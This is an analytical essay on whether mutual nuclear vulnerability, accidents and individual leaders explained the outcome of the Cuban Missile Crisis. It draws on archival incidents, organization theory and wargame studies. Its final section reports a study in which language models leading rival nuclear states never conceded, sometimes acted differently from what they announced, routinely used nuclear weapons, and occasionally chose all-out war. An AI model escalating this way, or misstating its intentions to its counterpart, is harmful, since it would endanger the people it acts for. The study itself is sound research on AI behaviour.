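Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but neither controlled every pilot, submarine captain and radar operator who might have started one. Critics of the nuclear revolution thesis argue that the precautions states take against a first strike increase this danger. If they are right, the vulnerability that makes leaders cautious also reduces their control over the weapons, and a crisis can end in nuclear war while both leaders are trying to settle it.

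### Why protecting the weapons makes accidents more likely

A government that fears losing its nuclear forces to a first strike can spread its bombers over more airfields, keep some in the air, prepare its missiles to fire sooner, and let commanders use their weapons if they lose contact with the capital. These measures make retaliation more certain, but they also put armed weapons in more places and give the people handling them less time to check an order or a warning. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Leaders want weapons that always fire when ordered and never fire otherwise, and measures that serve one goal often undermine the other.

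Both alliances took steps in October 1962 that raised the risk of accidental war. The Strategic Air Command sent bombers to civilian airports and kept dozens of others in the air with nuclear weapons aboard. Eisenhower had secretly authorized some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president, and Kennedy had left those instructions in force. Kramer (1995) reports in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, declared a joint alert on 23 October.

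A crisis also makes false warnings more convincing. Suppose a radar never misses a real attack but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a false one in any given hour. In peacetime, an officer might put the chance of an attack in that hour at 1 in a million, in which case a warning is only about 1 percent likely to be real. In a crisis, the officer might put the chance at 1 in 1,000, and should then conclude that the same warning is about 91 percent likely to be real. These figures are invented, but they show how an officer who overestimates the danger of attack will also put too much trust in a false alarm.

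Secure forces reduce the danger of accidental war, because a president who knows that his submarines can retaliate later does not have to act immediately on a radar report. The United States had such forces in 1962 but the Soviet Union did not, so Moscow had more reason to fire early. The argument that nuclear forces raise the risk of accidental war therefore applies most strongly to a lopsided balance like that of 1962, and less to the secure mutual vulnerability that Jervis described. Even a vulnerable state does not always choose readiness over safety. The Soviets stored most of their warheads in Cuba away from the missiles, which made an accident less likely but a launch slower.

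### Sagan's argument and Waltz's reply

The American political scientist Scott Sagan made the fullest case for the danger of accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow traced failures in nuclear power plants and similar systems to two causes. One is complexity, which means that parts of the system interact in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the theory for specialists in hospital safety, a major accident in a system with both features becomes more probable over time whatever precautions people take. Some precautions add to the problem, because each backup device is another part that can fail or mislead.

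Other, more hopeful organization theorists think an organization can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, pay for backups, train staff constantly and learn from mistakes. Sagan saw that American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's pessimism. Everyone involved wanted to avoid an accidental war, money was plentiful, and the military could isolate and discipline its staff more strictly than any power company. If serious failures still occurred there, they would probably occur anywhere.

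Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound the signal for war. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors and were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. An alarm meant to protect the force from saboteurs had nearly caused it to launch nuclear-armed aircraft by mistake.

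Sagan also thought that Perrow's theory left out too much politics. In his published debate with Waltz, he argues that military organizations follow routines, lose sight of their larger purpose, and consist of units with conflicting interests. A unit that has made a mistake may hide it, so the organization doesn't learn from it. Sagan compares the superpowers' record in the Cold War to walking across thin ice. He suggests that the United States and Russia keep very small arsenals, with the warheads stored apart from the missiles and in civilian hands. That would prevent many accidents, but a small force in storage is also easier to destroy, which is the other side of Feaver's dilemma.

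Waltz answered that leaders and officers take exceptional care of nuclear weapons because they know how much harm an accident could do. He believed that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero." Since he also expected nuclear states to de-escalate if fighting began, he did not think one accident would lead to a general war. Sagan, by contrast, thought a first nuclear explosion would cause so much confusion that more mistakes and overreactions would follow.

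Waltz's reply is fairly persuasive about an isolated mistake that both governments can recognize. A president who learns that a single fighter has fired a nuclear missile over Siberia has every reason to telephone Moscow before doing anything else. He could not have done so in 1962, because the direct line between the two capitals opened only the following year. The reply is weaker against a false warning of a large attack, because leaders would have minutes to decide and would not know the warning was false.

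### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about the torpedoes. On 23 October McNamara told the Navy to signal submerged submarines to surface, and its ships and aircraft dropped practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades as the signal. The destroyers also dropped actual grenades. Blanton reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be* that sailors packed these in toilet-paper tubes, which held the firing mechanism in place so that the grenades went off only when the cardboard fell apart deep under water, next to the submarine.

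On 27 October a group of American warships led by the aircraft carrier *Randolph* cornered the Soviet submarine B-59. Its batteries were nearly flat, its crew were fainting from heat and bad air, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard. The submarine surfaced that evening among American destroyers.

The story that B-59 nearly fired its nuclear torpedo comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he describes Savitsky ordering the torpedo to battle readiness and shouting, "We're going to blast them now!" Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in 1997, and placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced. Accounts have since emerged from two other men aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov,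 and from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines.

| Witness | Where he was | What nearly happened | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Inside B-59 | Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo readied while submerged | He mastered his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | After surfacing, the captain might have dived and assumed that war had begun | Searchlights dazzled him until he could see that the plane was firing past the submarine |
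| Ketov | Aboard B-4 | After surfacing, Savitsky called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo | A signals officer blocked the ladder, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Inside B-59 | Savitsky gave the order before surfacing and, according to Leonenko, again afterwards | He changed his mind the first time, and Arkhipov cancelled the second order |

Both versions may be true. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, argues that Savitsky could have given one order underwater and another on the surface. But the witnesses are less independent than they look. Ketov was on a different submarine, and the National Security Archive notes that Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov also did not see what happened on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he never mentioned a nuclear order or his part in stopping one. He was angry about press coverage that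 he thought defamed the Soviet navy, so he had a motive to leave things out.

Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, warns that both main books on the submarines contain tall tales. He dismisses a claim that American Tracker aircraft fired machine guns, because Trackers carried none. An American signaller on the destroyer *Cony* remembered a different plane dropping bright flares for its cameras. The Soviet officers may well have mistaken these for gunfire. If so, the encounter was dangerous even though the plane did not shoot.

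Witnesses and historians also disagree about what Savitsky knew and whether he had the authority to fire the nuclear torpedo. Drent writes that Savitsky had received the American surfacing instructions through Moscow. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine commanders told interviewers they never received them. It also reports that the commanders had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. Drent finds it more credible that they needed a special order from the defence minister. When Nikolai Shumkov, captain of B-130, ordered his torpedoes prepared during a similar chase, an officer reminded him that the nuclear one needed permission from headquarters. Shumkov later said he had only been trying to impress the political officer and never meant to fire it, "because we would go up with it if we did."

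Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo. Several men who served with him say so, and few sailors would invent that about their own captain. It is much less certain that he would have fired it. The National Security Archive concludes that the order he gave on the surface never reached the officer in charge of the weapon. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky gave the order Orlov described. Orlov himself thought an accident with the weapon, caused by exhausted men and failing machinery, was more likely than a deliberate launch.

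Blanton said in 2002 that Arkhipov "saved the world". That overstates the evidence, since Orlov credits Savitsky with calming down after talking to two officers, and an explosion at sea might not have led to general war. But Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have responded with its own nuclear weapons, and American carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges aboard. Savranskaya, who interviewed the submariners, concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) that conditions at sea might have led commanders more than once to consider using nuclear weapons.

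### The two U-2 flights of 27 October

On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Nobody had thought to cancel the routine mission. The northern lights kept him from steering by the stars, and he strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Because of the alert, the American planes carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and little but the pilots' discipline prevented a launch. Maultsby, almost out of fuel, glided back to Alaska before the two groups of fighters met.

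The evidence for this incident is very good. Both governments knew of it within a day, and Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that an intruding plane could be mistaken for a nuclear bomber, which "might push us to a fateful step". How close it came to disaster is harder to judge. Disaster would have required the fighters to meet, an American pilot to use a nuclear missile, and Moscow to treat the explosion as the start of a war, each of which was possible but unlikely.

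The downing of Major Anderson's U-2 over Cuba was more serious, because Soviet officers fired without permission and killed him. They had been expecting an American attack, and Cuban gunners had begun shooting at low-flying planes that morning. When Soviet radar tracked the U-2, officers could not reach General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba. Two of his subordinates, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, decided to shoot the plane down rather than let it leave with photographs of Soviet positions. Malinovsky, the defence minister, told Pliyev the next day that his men had been too hasty.

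Malinovsky's message and the recollections of several Soviet officers agree on the main point, though the details come from interviews given decades later. In Washington, ExComm assumed that Moscow had chosen to escalate. That mistake could have started a war, because an American reprisal would have been a response to a decision Khrushchev had never made. Nobody in the Soviet chain of command prevented this, and the incident went no further because Kennedy decided not to strike back at once.

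The incident is good evidence about nuclear control, even though no nuclear weapon was involved. Khrushchev had given a clear order, but his disciplined officers broke it within days because they thought war was about to start. A rule that only Moscow could release nuclear weapons depended on the same kind of obedience.

### Who could fire the Soviet weapons in Cuba

When Gribkov revealed the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in 1992, he also said that Pliyev had been free to use them against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Blanton recalls that experts on Soviet command did not believe the disclosure, but later documents proved there were even more of these weapons than Gribkov had described.

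Khrushchev seems to have given Pliyev some authority over the use of nuclear weapons orally in the summer. In September the defence ministry drafted a written order letting him use the short-range weapons if an invasion cut him off from Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. Malin's notes suggest that the Presidium considered giving this permission on 22 October but decided against it. That night Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack with everything except his nuclear weapons. On 27 October Moscow repeated that he could not use them without its approval.

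So by the most dangerous days of the crisis, Pliyev did not have the authority that some early accounts gave him, but he probably had the physical ability to use the weapons without it. Soviet weapons in Cuba had no electronic locks that only Moscow could open. Special units guarded the warheads, and moving some warheads to their launchers would have taken hours, but these units were also on the island. According to the journalist Michael Dobbs, Soviet troops moved cruise missiles into position near the American base at Guantanamo on the night of 26 October.

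An invasion would have severely strained Moscow's ban. American bombing would have cut communications, and officers about to lose their warheads would have had to choose between using them and letting the Americans take them. They might have obeyed the ban, as Pliyev did throughout the crisis. But Kennedy would have ordered the landing believing that he was starting a conventional battle. Carrying out the plan his advisers were already preparing could therefore have led to inadvertent escalation, even without broken equipment or a panicking captain.

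### A missile test and a false radar warning

Before dawn on 26 October, the Air Force launched an intercontinental missile without a warhead from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California toward the Pacific in a scheduled test. The Air Force had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base when the alert began, but nobody had stopped the test. Bernstein lists this among the most dangerous errors of the crisis because Soviet agents might have taken the launch for the start of an American attack.

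The launch certainly took place, but there is no sign that any Soviet official misread it. In 1962 the Soviet Union had no satellites that could detect a launch, so an agent near the base would have had to see the missile, know about the warheads on the others, and get a report to Moscow before the test was over. The incident shows bad judgement by an organization following its timetable, but it is weak evidence that war was near.

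Another of Bernstein's examples seems more dangerous. On 24 October the Strategic Air Command sent its order for DEFCON 2 over an open channel, where Soviet listeners could hear it. The order put real nuclear forces on alert, and Moscow could have seen it as preparation for a first strike.

The false radar warning came on the morning of 28 October, at about the time Moscow radio was broadcasting Khrushchev's decision to withdraw. Operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported to the North American air defence command in Colorado that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. The Air Force had hurriedly turned the Moorestown radar toward Cuba to give some warning of an attack. Someone had loaded a training tape that simulated a launch from the island just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the two for a real missile. Other radars that should have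 checked the report were not working with Moorestown.

Officers in Colorado waited, and nothing exploded. The operators discovered the tape only afterwards. This is the best example of Perrow's theory in the crisis, because the tape and the satellite were harmless separately and no designer had planned for them to coincide. Sagan found the incident in military records made at the time, so the evidence for it is better than for the B-59 incident. But the report concerned a single missile, and the men who received it had nothing to gain by acting before it landed. A false report of hundreds of missiles would have put them under much more pressure to act.

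### Whether scholars exaggerate the near misses

Some scholars think these incidents were less dangerous than they sound. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reviewed dozens of alleged close calls since 1945 in a 2017 article and argued that caution and working safeguards explain the absence of nuclear war better than luck does. People who call an incident a near miss often assume that every remaining safeguard would also have failed. At Volk Field, for instance, even if the interceptors had taken off, their pilots would have found no Soviet bombers to shoot at.

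Memory and publicity also distort the record. Retired officers like to tell dramatic stories, and the most dramatic version of the B-59 incident has spread much further than the doubts about it. Preble and Ruiz write that one crisis came within "a single individual's judgment call" of going nuclear. This may be true of B-59, but the testimony is too uncertain to support such a confident claim.

The known incidents may also understate the danger. Sagan spent years requesting secret files to get his evidence, and believed he had found only a small part of what happened. Most of the well-documented cases are American because American archives are more open, and Soviet forces are unlikely to have made far fewer mistakes. The submariners kept quiet about B-59 for more than thirty years. Their draft report of December 1962 doesn't mention any such incident. The National Security Archive takes this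 as a sign of concealment, but it could also mean there was little to report.

Sagan and his critics often agree on the facts but differ over whether a near miss counts as a success or a failure of the safeguards. When an officer stops the interceptors on the runway, a hopeful theorist sees a safeguard that worked, while Sagan sees several that failed and one man who happened to arrive in time. Sagan's reading is more convincing where something nobody had planned prevented disaster, such as, in Plokhy's account, a signals officer getting stuck in a hatch with his searchlight. It is less convincing about Moorestown, where trained officers received a mistaken report and sensibly waited.

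### Why peace does not prove that the risk was low

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars and officials have become overconfident about controlling nuclear crises. He uses "luck" to mean that something other than the decision-makers' control prevented a nuclear explosion. Because the crisis ended well, people are tempted to assume that somebody was managing it and to credit the outcome to whatever the leaders did. They then draw lessons about controlling the next crisis from one in which control failed.

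Simple arithmetic supports him by showing that one peaceful outcome is only weak evidence that a crisis was safe rather than very dangerous. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of war in October 1962 was 1 percent or 33 percent, the low end of the odds that Kennedy reportedly gave Sorensen afterwards. The chance of peace was then either 99 percent or 67 percent. Learning that there was peace should therefore raise this person's confidence in the 1 percent figure only from 50 percent to 99/(99 + 67), or about 60 percent.

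The absence of nuclear war since 1962 is somewhat stronger evidence about the risk. If the risk had been 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 64 years would have been under 4 percent, so the average risk was probably lower. But the chance would have been about 53 percent at a risk of 1 percent a year, and about 94 percent at 0.1 percent. The record cannot show which of these two lower risks is closer to the truth, though one is ten times the other.

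The same reasoning limits what Sagan can claim. A list of frightening incidents does not prove that the risk of war was high, because nobody can measure how often a bear on a fence or a furious captain would lead to war. Pelopidas's argument is best taken as a warning against treating the peaceful ending of 1962 as proof that mutual vulnerability works. Vulnerability may still have greatly reduced the danger of a deliberate war.

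### Whether fear of accidents restrained the leaders

Defenders of the thesis can argue that the risk of accidental war itself encouraged restraint. Jervis counted the possibility of losing control among the restraints on leaders, and Schelling thought leaders could use that possibility on purpose. Blanton, who stresses how dangerous the crisis was, also writes that both leaders stepped back because of a "mutual sense of events spinning out of control".

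There is evidence that leaders on both sides worried about accidental war. When McNamara explained the practice depth charges to ExComm on 24 October, Robert Kennedy noted that the president put his hand to his face and closed his fist. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* quotes the president asking whether they could avoid having their first exchange with a Russian submarine, "almost anything but that". On 22 October, Kennedy had told the Joint Chiefs to make sure that American missile crews in Turkey and Italy would not fire without his express order. Khrushchev tightened his own control over the warheads in Cuba and mentioned the U-2 over Siberia in the letter that ended the crisis.

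But one or both leaders did not know about several of the worst incidents, and so could not react to them.

| Incident | What Kennedy knew before the settlement | What Khrushchev knew before the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| B-59 | That the Navy was hunting submarines, but not that they had nuclear torpedoes | That the submarines had nuclear torpedoes, but apparently not what happened on B-59 |
| U-2 over Siberia | Yes | Yes |
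| U-2 shot down over Cuba | The loss, but not that local officers had acted on their own | Yes |
| Battlefield weapons in Cuba | That there were launchers able to fire nuclear rockets, but not that the warheads had arrived | Yes |
| Vandenberg test | No sign that he considered it | No sign that he heard of it |
| Moorestown warning | No sign that he heard of it in time | No |

A defender can fairly answer that leaders need only a general fear that something may go wrong. Kennedy, who had served in the navy and distrusted his generals' assurances, had some of that fear. But Bernstein finds that nobody in ExComm dwelt on the likelihood of a catastrophic error, and that the members usually assumed their orders would be understood and obeyed. If they underestimated the risk of accidents, they saw less reason to compromise than there was. The accidents of 27 October also came too late to explain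 why Khrushchev first wanted a settlement.

Fear of accidents can still reduce the danger by making leaders end a crisis sooner. If the chance of a disastrous accident is 1 percent a day, the risk is about 6 percent over six days of confrontation and about 26 percent over thirty. Leaders who settle in the first week avoid most of that risk. But they still face some risk each day they negotiate, and the alerts they order to protect their forces or to look determined may increase it.

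Khrushchev's restraint also did not reach everyone under his command. By the evening of 27 October he was close to accepting a settlement, but Savitsky, who had no contact with Moscow, thought the war might already have begun. Another danger was that Kennedy did not know Soviet troops in Cuba could use nuclear weapons against a landing. He kept an invasion ready for the following week, though he would almost certainly have been more reluctant to invade if he had known.

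## Whether different leaders would have reached the same outcome

If the nuclear revolution thesis is right, a different president and premier would also have stopped short of war in October 1962. Whether that would prove structural thinking right depends partly on what counts as structure.

### What counts as structure

Scholars mean different things when they call an explanation structural. Waltz used the word narrowly in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), defining the structure of world politics by anarchy, meaning that no government stands above the states, and by the distribution of power among them. He treated a state's ideology, constitution and leader as features of the state rather than of the structure.

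Nuclear weapons do not fit easily into Waltz's definition of structure. They add to a state's power, but he thought they kept the peace even when one side had many more than the other. Under that definition, a world with two great powers also has the same structure before and after both acquire second-strike capability. Waltz therefore treated nuclear weapons as a property of the states that own them, and so explained much of the long peace by something other than structure. His definition may be too strict. Whether the United States could disarm the Soviet Union depended on the forces of both, so vulnerability is a relation between states, much like the distribution of power.

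Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist, avoids the problem by starting from technology. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that the most important facts about world politics are material ones, chiefly how much violent harm people can do to each other and how quickly. Geography and the available weapons determine both for everyone, however many great powers there are. On this view, nuclear weapons themselves changed the structure of world politics. Deudney finds this much less comforting than Waltz does. He thinks that once states can destroy each other so quickly, anarchy is no longer safe, and they need binding restraints on the weapons.

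*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) defines structural risk without relying on any theory of world politics. The paper is about technology policy, but the definition applies more widely. Structure is the environment and incentives in which people act, and a risk is structural if it would stay much the same when one person behaved differently. The paper suggests that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. Its example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables may have pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilization even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

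The nuclear revolution thesis is structural in Deudney's sense, because it begins with what the weapons can do. It also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, because it implies that replacing the leader would change little. It fits Waltz's definition badly. The distribution of power in 1962 favored the United States, but according to the thesis this advantage hardly mattered.

### What Allison's models explain

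In *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison criticizes the habit of treating a government as one person who has a goal, compares the options and picks the best. He calls this the rational actor model. Waltz and Jervis both rely on something like it when they argue that a state that foresees ruin will draw back. Allison first explains the crisis with this model, then explains it twice more, each time with a different idea of what a government is.

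Allison's organizational-process model treats a government as a collection of large organizations with their own routines, in which leaders mostly choose among things these organizations already know how to do. Khrushchev wanted to keep the missiles in Cuba secret, but his forces did little to hide the launch sites and built them in the same layout they used at home, which American analysts recognized. A single planner who wanted secrecy would hardly have done this. Allison argued that Soviet rocket units had never needed to camouflage their sites at home and followed their usual procedure in Cuba.

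Soviet documents released in 2022 support part of this answer. Preble and Ruiz draw on research in these documents by the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok. Officers who surveyed the island saw immediately that its sparse palm trees could not conceal missiles, but Khrushchev never heard this. The expedition had no interpreters, lacked maps, and brought electrical equipment that did not work with the local supply. Its camouflage nets were coloured for Russian foliage and stood out in Cuba. Somebody had thought about concealment, then, and it failed as much because bad news did not reach the top as because of routine.

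Allison applied the same model to the American air strike. He argued that the Air Force adapted an existing plan for attacking Cuba, which made the strike much larger than Kennedy had in mind. The Air Force also classed the missiles as mobile, although moving them would have taken days, so planners thought some might escape. If he was right, military routine made the strike less attractive and the blockade more likely to be chosen. The tapes show that the Joint Chiefs also deliberately favored a large attack because they expected a small one to invite reprisals.

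In the governmental-politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, stakes and skills, and may be one that few of them wanted at first. This explains why the blockade could win support from both advisers who hoped to negotiate and advisers who saw it as a first step toward bombing. A single decision-maker would not have needed a policy that suited both groups. The model also explains why Kennedy hid the missile trade, since he was dealing with allies, Congress and his own advisers as well as Khrushchev.

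Allison summed up part of this model as "where you stand depends on where you sit." This only partly fits ExComm. The Joint Chiefs wanted to attack, as the saying predicts, but McNamara, who ran the same department, argued for the blockade. On 19 October, Dillon favored an air strike, though the department he ran, the Treasury, had nothing to gain from one. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president chooses his advisers and decides which of them to listen to, so their bargaining matters only as much as he allows. The final offer to Khrushchev supports his argument, because Kennedy settled it with a handful of advisers and kept it from the rest of ExComm.

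Allison's book, which people often cite as a refutation of structural explanation, weakens the picture of a government reasoning as one mind. But organizational routine is itself structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, since replacing one Air Force planner or one missile-site commander would probably have changed nothing. The political model gives individuals more weight, though much of what they do still comes from the posts they hold.

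### Changing the person and keeping the situation

The most direct way to judge a structural explanation is to ask whether different leaders in the same situation would have reached the same outcome. Nobody can run this test on 1962, but the people around Kennedy and Khrushchev give some idea of the answer.

Structural factors do not explain well why the crisis began. Every member of the Soviet leadership faced the same American missiles and threat to Cuba, but Khrushchev was the one who proposed the deployment. Mikoyan opposed it, and several aides preferred an open defence pact. Soviet weakness gave any leader a reason to want more missiles within range of the United States, but not to ship them across the Atlantic in secret. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, they listed Cuba among his reckless ventures in the indictment they prepared. They had an interest in blaming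 him, and most of them had gone along with the plan, but it is hard to name another Soviet leader who would have thought of it.

The ExComm debates suggest what other leaders might have done in Kennedy's place. Taylor, Bundy and the Joint Chiefs had the same intelligence and faced the same nuclear threat, and they recommended an air strike. Kennedy also had little support for the missile trade when Khrushchev demanded it in public. If Taylor had been president and followed his own advice, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers in Cuba within days. This is good evidence that not everyone who understood nuclear vulnerability felt compelled to show restraint.

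The advice Kennedy received is limited evidence of what another president would have done. Preble and Ruiz argue, against Kroenig's use of advisers' testimony, that ExComm members bore "considerably less psychological and emotional pressure" than Kennedy, whose decision could have started a nuclear war. They use this to show that Kennedy's opinion counts for more than Dillon's. But if the pressure came with the office, any president would have felt it. Taylor might have been more careful as president than as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, because an adviser can recommend force knowing that someone else will weigh the objections.

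Richard Nixon is the most plausible alternative president, because he narrowly lost the 1960 election. By his own account, he advised Kennedy after the Bay of Pigs to find a legal justification and invade Cuba. A President Nixon might therefore have removed Castro in 1961, before the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba. His advice is weaker evidence of how he would have acted in October 1962, when an invasion meant fighting thousands of Soviet troops and he would have had to give the order himself.

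Castro is a harder case for the view that responsibility makes leaders cautious. He was responsible for a country that a nuclear war would have destroyed almost at once, yet he urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. The critical-risk formula suggests that vulnerability restrains leaders who believe conceding will save something. Castro no longer believed this, because he thought an invasion was nearly certain and that he would lose everything in it. Conceding therefore looked hardly better to him than disaster, and almost no risk seemed too high.

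Kennedy and Khrushchev had little in common, but both still had something to lose, and both moved toward a settlement. Kennedy was 45, rich and deliberate, while Khrushchev was a 68-year-old former metalworker who liked dramatic gestures. Preble and Ruiz quote Campbell Craig's view that both men offered more than the other side had demanded and hurried to secure a deal despite the political damage. If two such different people backed down in the same week, the danger they shared is a natural explanation.

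Craig's account makes Kennedy and Khrushchev sound more alike than they were, since Khrushchev raised his demands on 27 October. Their decisions also weren't independent, because each made it easier for the other to stop. Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba let Khrushchev call his retreat a success. In notes for a letter to Castro, Khrushchev wrote that the Soviet Union had achieved its goal, having "wrung a statement from America" that it would not invade.

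It is less clear that Khrushchev also needed the United States to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded from Presidium records that he had decided to accept the American promise not to invade Cuba before Dobrynin's cable about Turkey reached the meeting on 28 October. If they are right, a president who refused the trade might have obtained the same settlement, provided he had not already started bombing. Kennedy would then have contributed more by giving Khrushchev time to answer than by secretly conceding the missiles in Turkey.

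### Wargames with American officials

Wargames come closer to testing the effect of changing leaders, because different people play through similar crises. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of games in which senior American officials and officers faced imaginary crises that might lead to nuclear war, to learn why the players decided against nuclear attacks. The players debated their choices afterwards, and the government has been more willing to release records of those debates than comparable records of real crises.

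According to Ludvik (2019) in *Article Review 120*, Pauly searched the records of 26 games held between 1958 and 1972 for five kinds of reason for not using nuclear weapons. The opponents had nuclear weapons in some games but not in others.

| Reason the players gave | Number of the 26 games in which it appears |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons would not be useful | 9 |
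| Damage to their country's reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Fear of setting a precedent | 1 |

Fear of retaliation was also the only recorded reason for restraint in five games, more than any other reason. The designers of the DETEX game tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and safe to use, but the players acting as American policymakers still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack. Restraint therefore persisted as the players changed, and the most common reason for it was fear of retaliation, as Jervis would expect.

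Some participants found the games realistic. John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide who had taken part in games that Schelling designed a few months before the missile crisis, remarked during the crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". But players know that nobody will die. Ludvik adds that the records contain little detail about many of the scenarios. Pauly's appendix describes one only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood aside, nobody needs a special theory to explain why the players did not use nuclear weapons. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable.

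The games also suggest that the choice of players matters. Undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at RAND in the 1950s, many people there had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few were cavalier about nuclear war. Their thinking also depended on whether they regarded such a war as possible, probable or almost inevitable. If caution depends on experience and expectations, structure restrains only people who have learned to see the danger in a certain way. Most people who reach high office may have learned to see it that way, which would explain the difference between the officials and the students.

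The greatest limitation in applying Pauly's study to 1962 is that it examined decisions about nuclear weapons, while ExComm was arguing about conventional bombing. An official could refuse to use nuclear weapons in every game and still recommend an air strike on Cuba. Bundy, whom Ludvik names as a participant in the wargames, recommended one. The games therefore suggest that many different Americans would have hesitated at the last step before nuclear war, but they are much weaker evidence that those people would have avoided the earlier steps.

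### Language models in the leaders' place

Researchers can now change the players more freely by using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear states. Newer models have since overtaken all three. He loosely based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union of 1958 to 1962. One has a young, Harvard-educated president and 1,944 nuclear warheads. The other has an unpredictable premier of humble origins, 347 warheads and a larger army.

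Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, and the options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

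In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne concludes that the players' character mattered more than the structure of the situation.

Payne's results also contain evidence for a structural explanation. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 percent of the games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation per game rose from nuclear signalling to just above strategic nuclear threats. The scenario changed, while the player and its arsenal stayed the same. A deadline is part of the situation, so this is a structural effect by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, though not by Waltz's. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect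 of the deadlines from the effects of other features of those scenarios.

The biggest difference from 1962 is that no model ever made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of their choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in less than two weeks, without firing a nuclear weapon.

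The game's rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. One side could therefore win a nuclear war, so the players lacked the thesis's main reason for restraint, which is that nobody can win one. Another explanation, from Payne, is that models reason about nuclear war without the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt. If he is right, mutual vulnerability restrains leaders through a fear that almost all humans share, and the words "whoever leads them" in the thesis cover people but not every possible decision-maker.

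All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases involved GPT-5.2. In the main text, Payne attributes those two to the accident rule, which raised less extreme nuclear actions to the highest level, but some of his notes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. If the main text is correct, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war even though it had chosen to stop just short of it.

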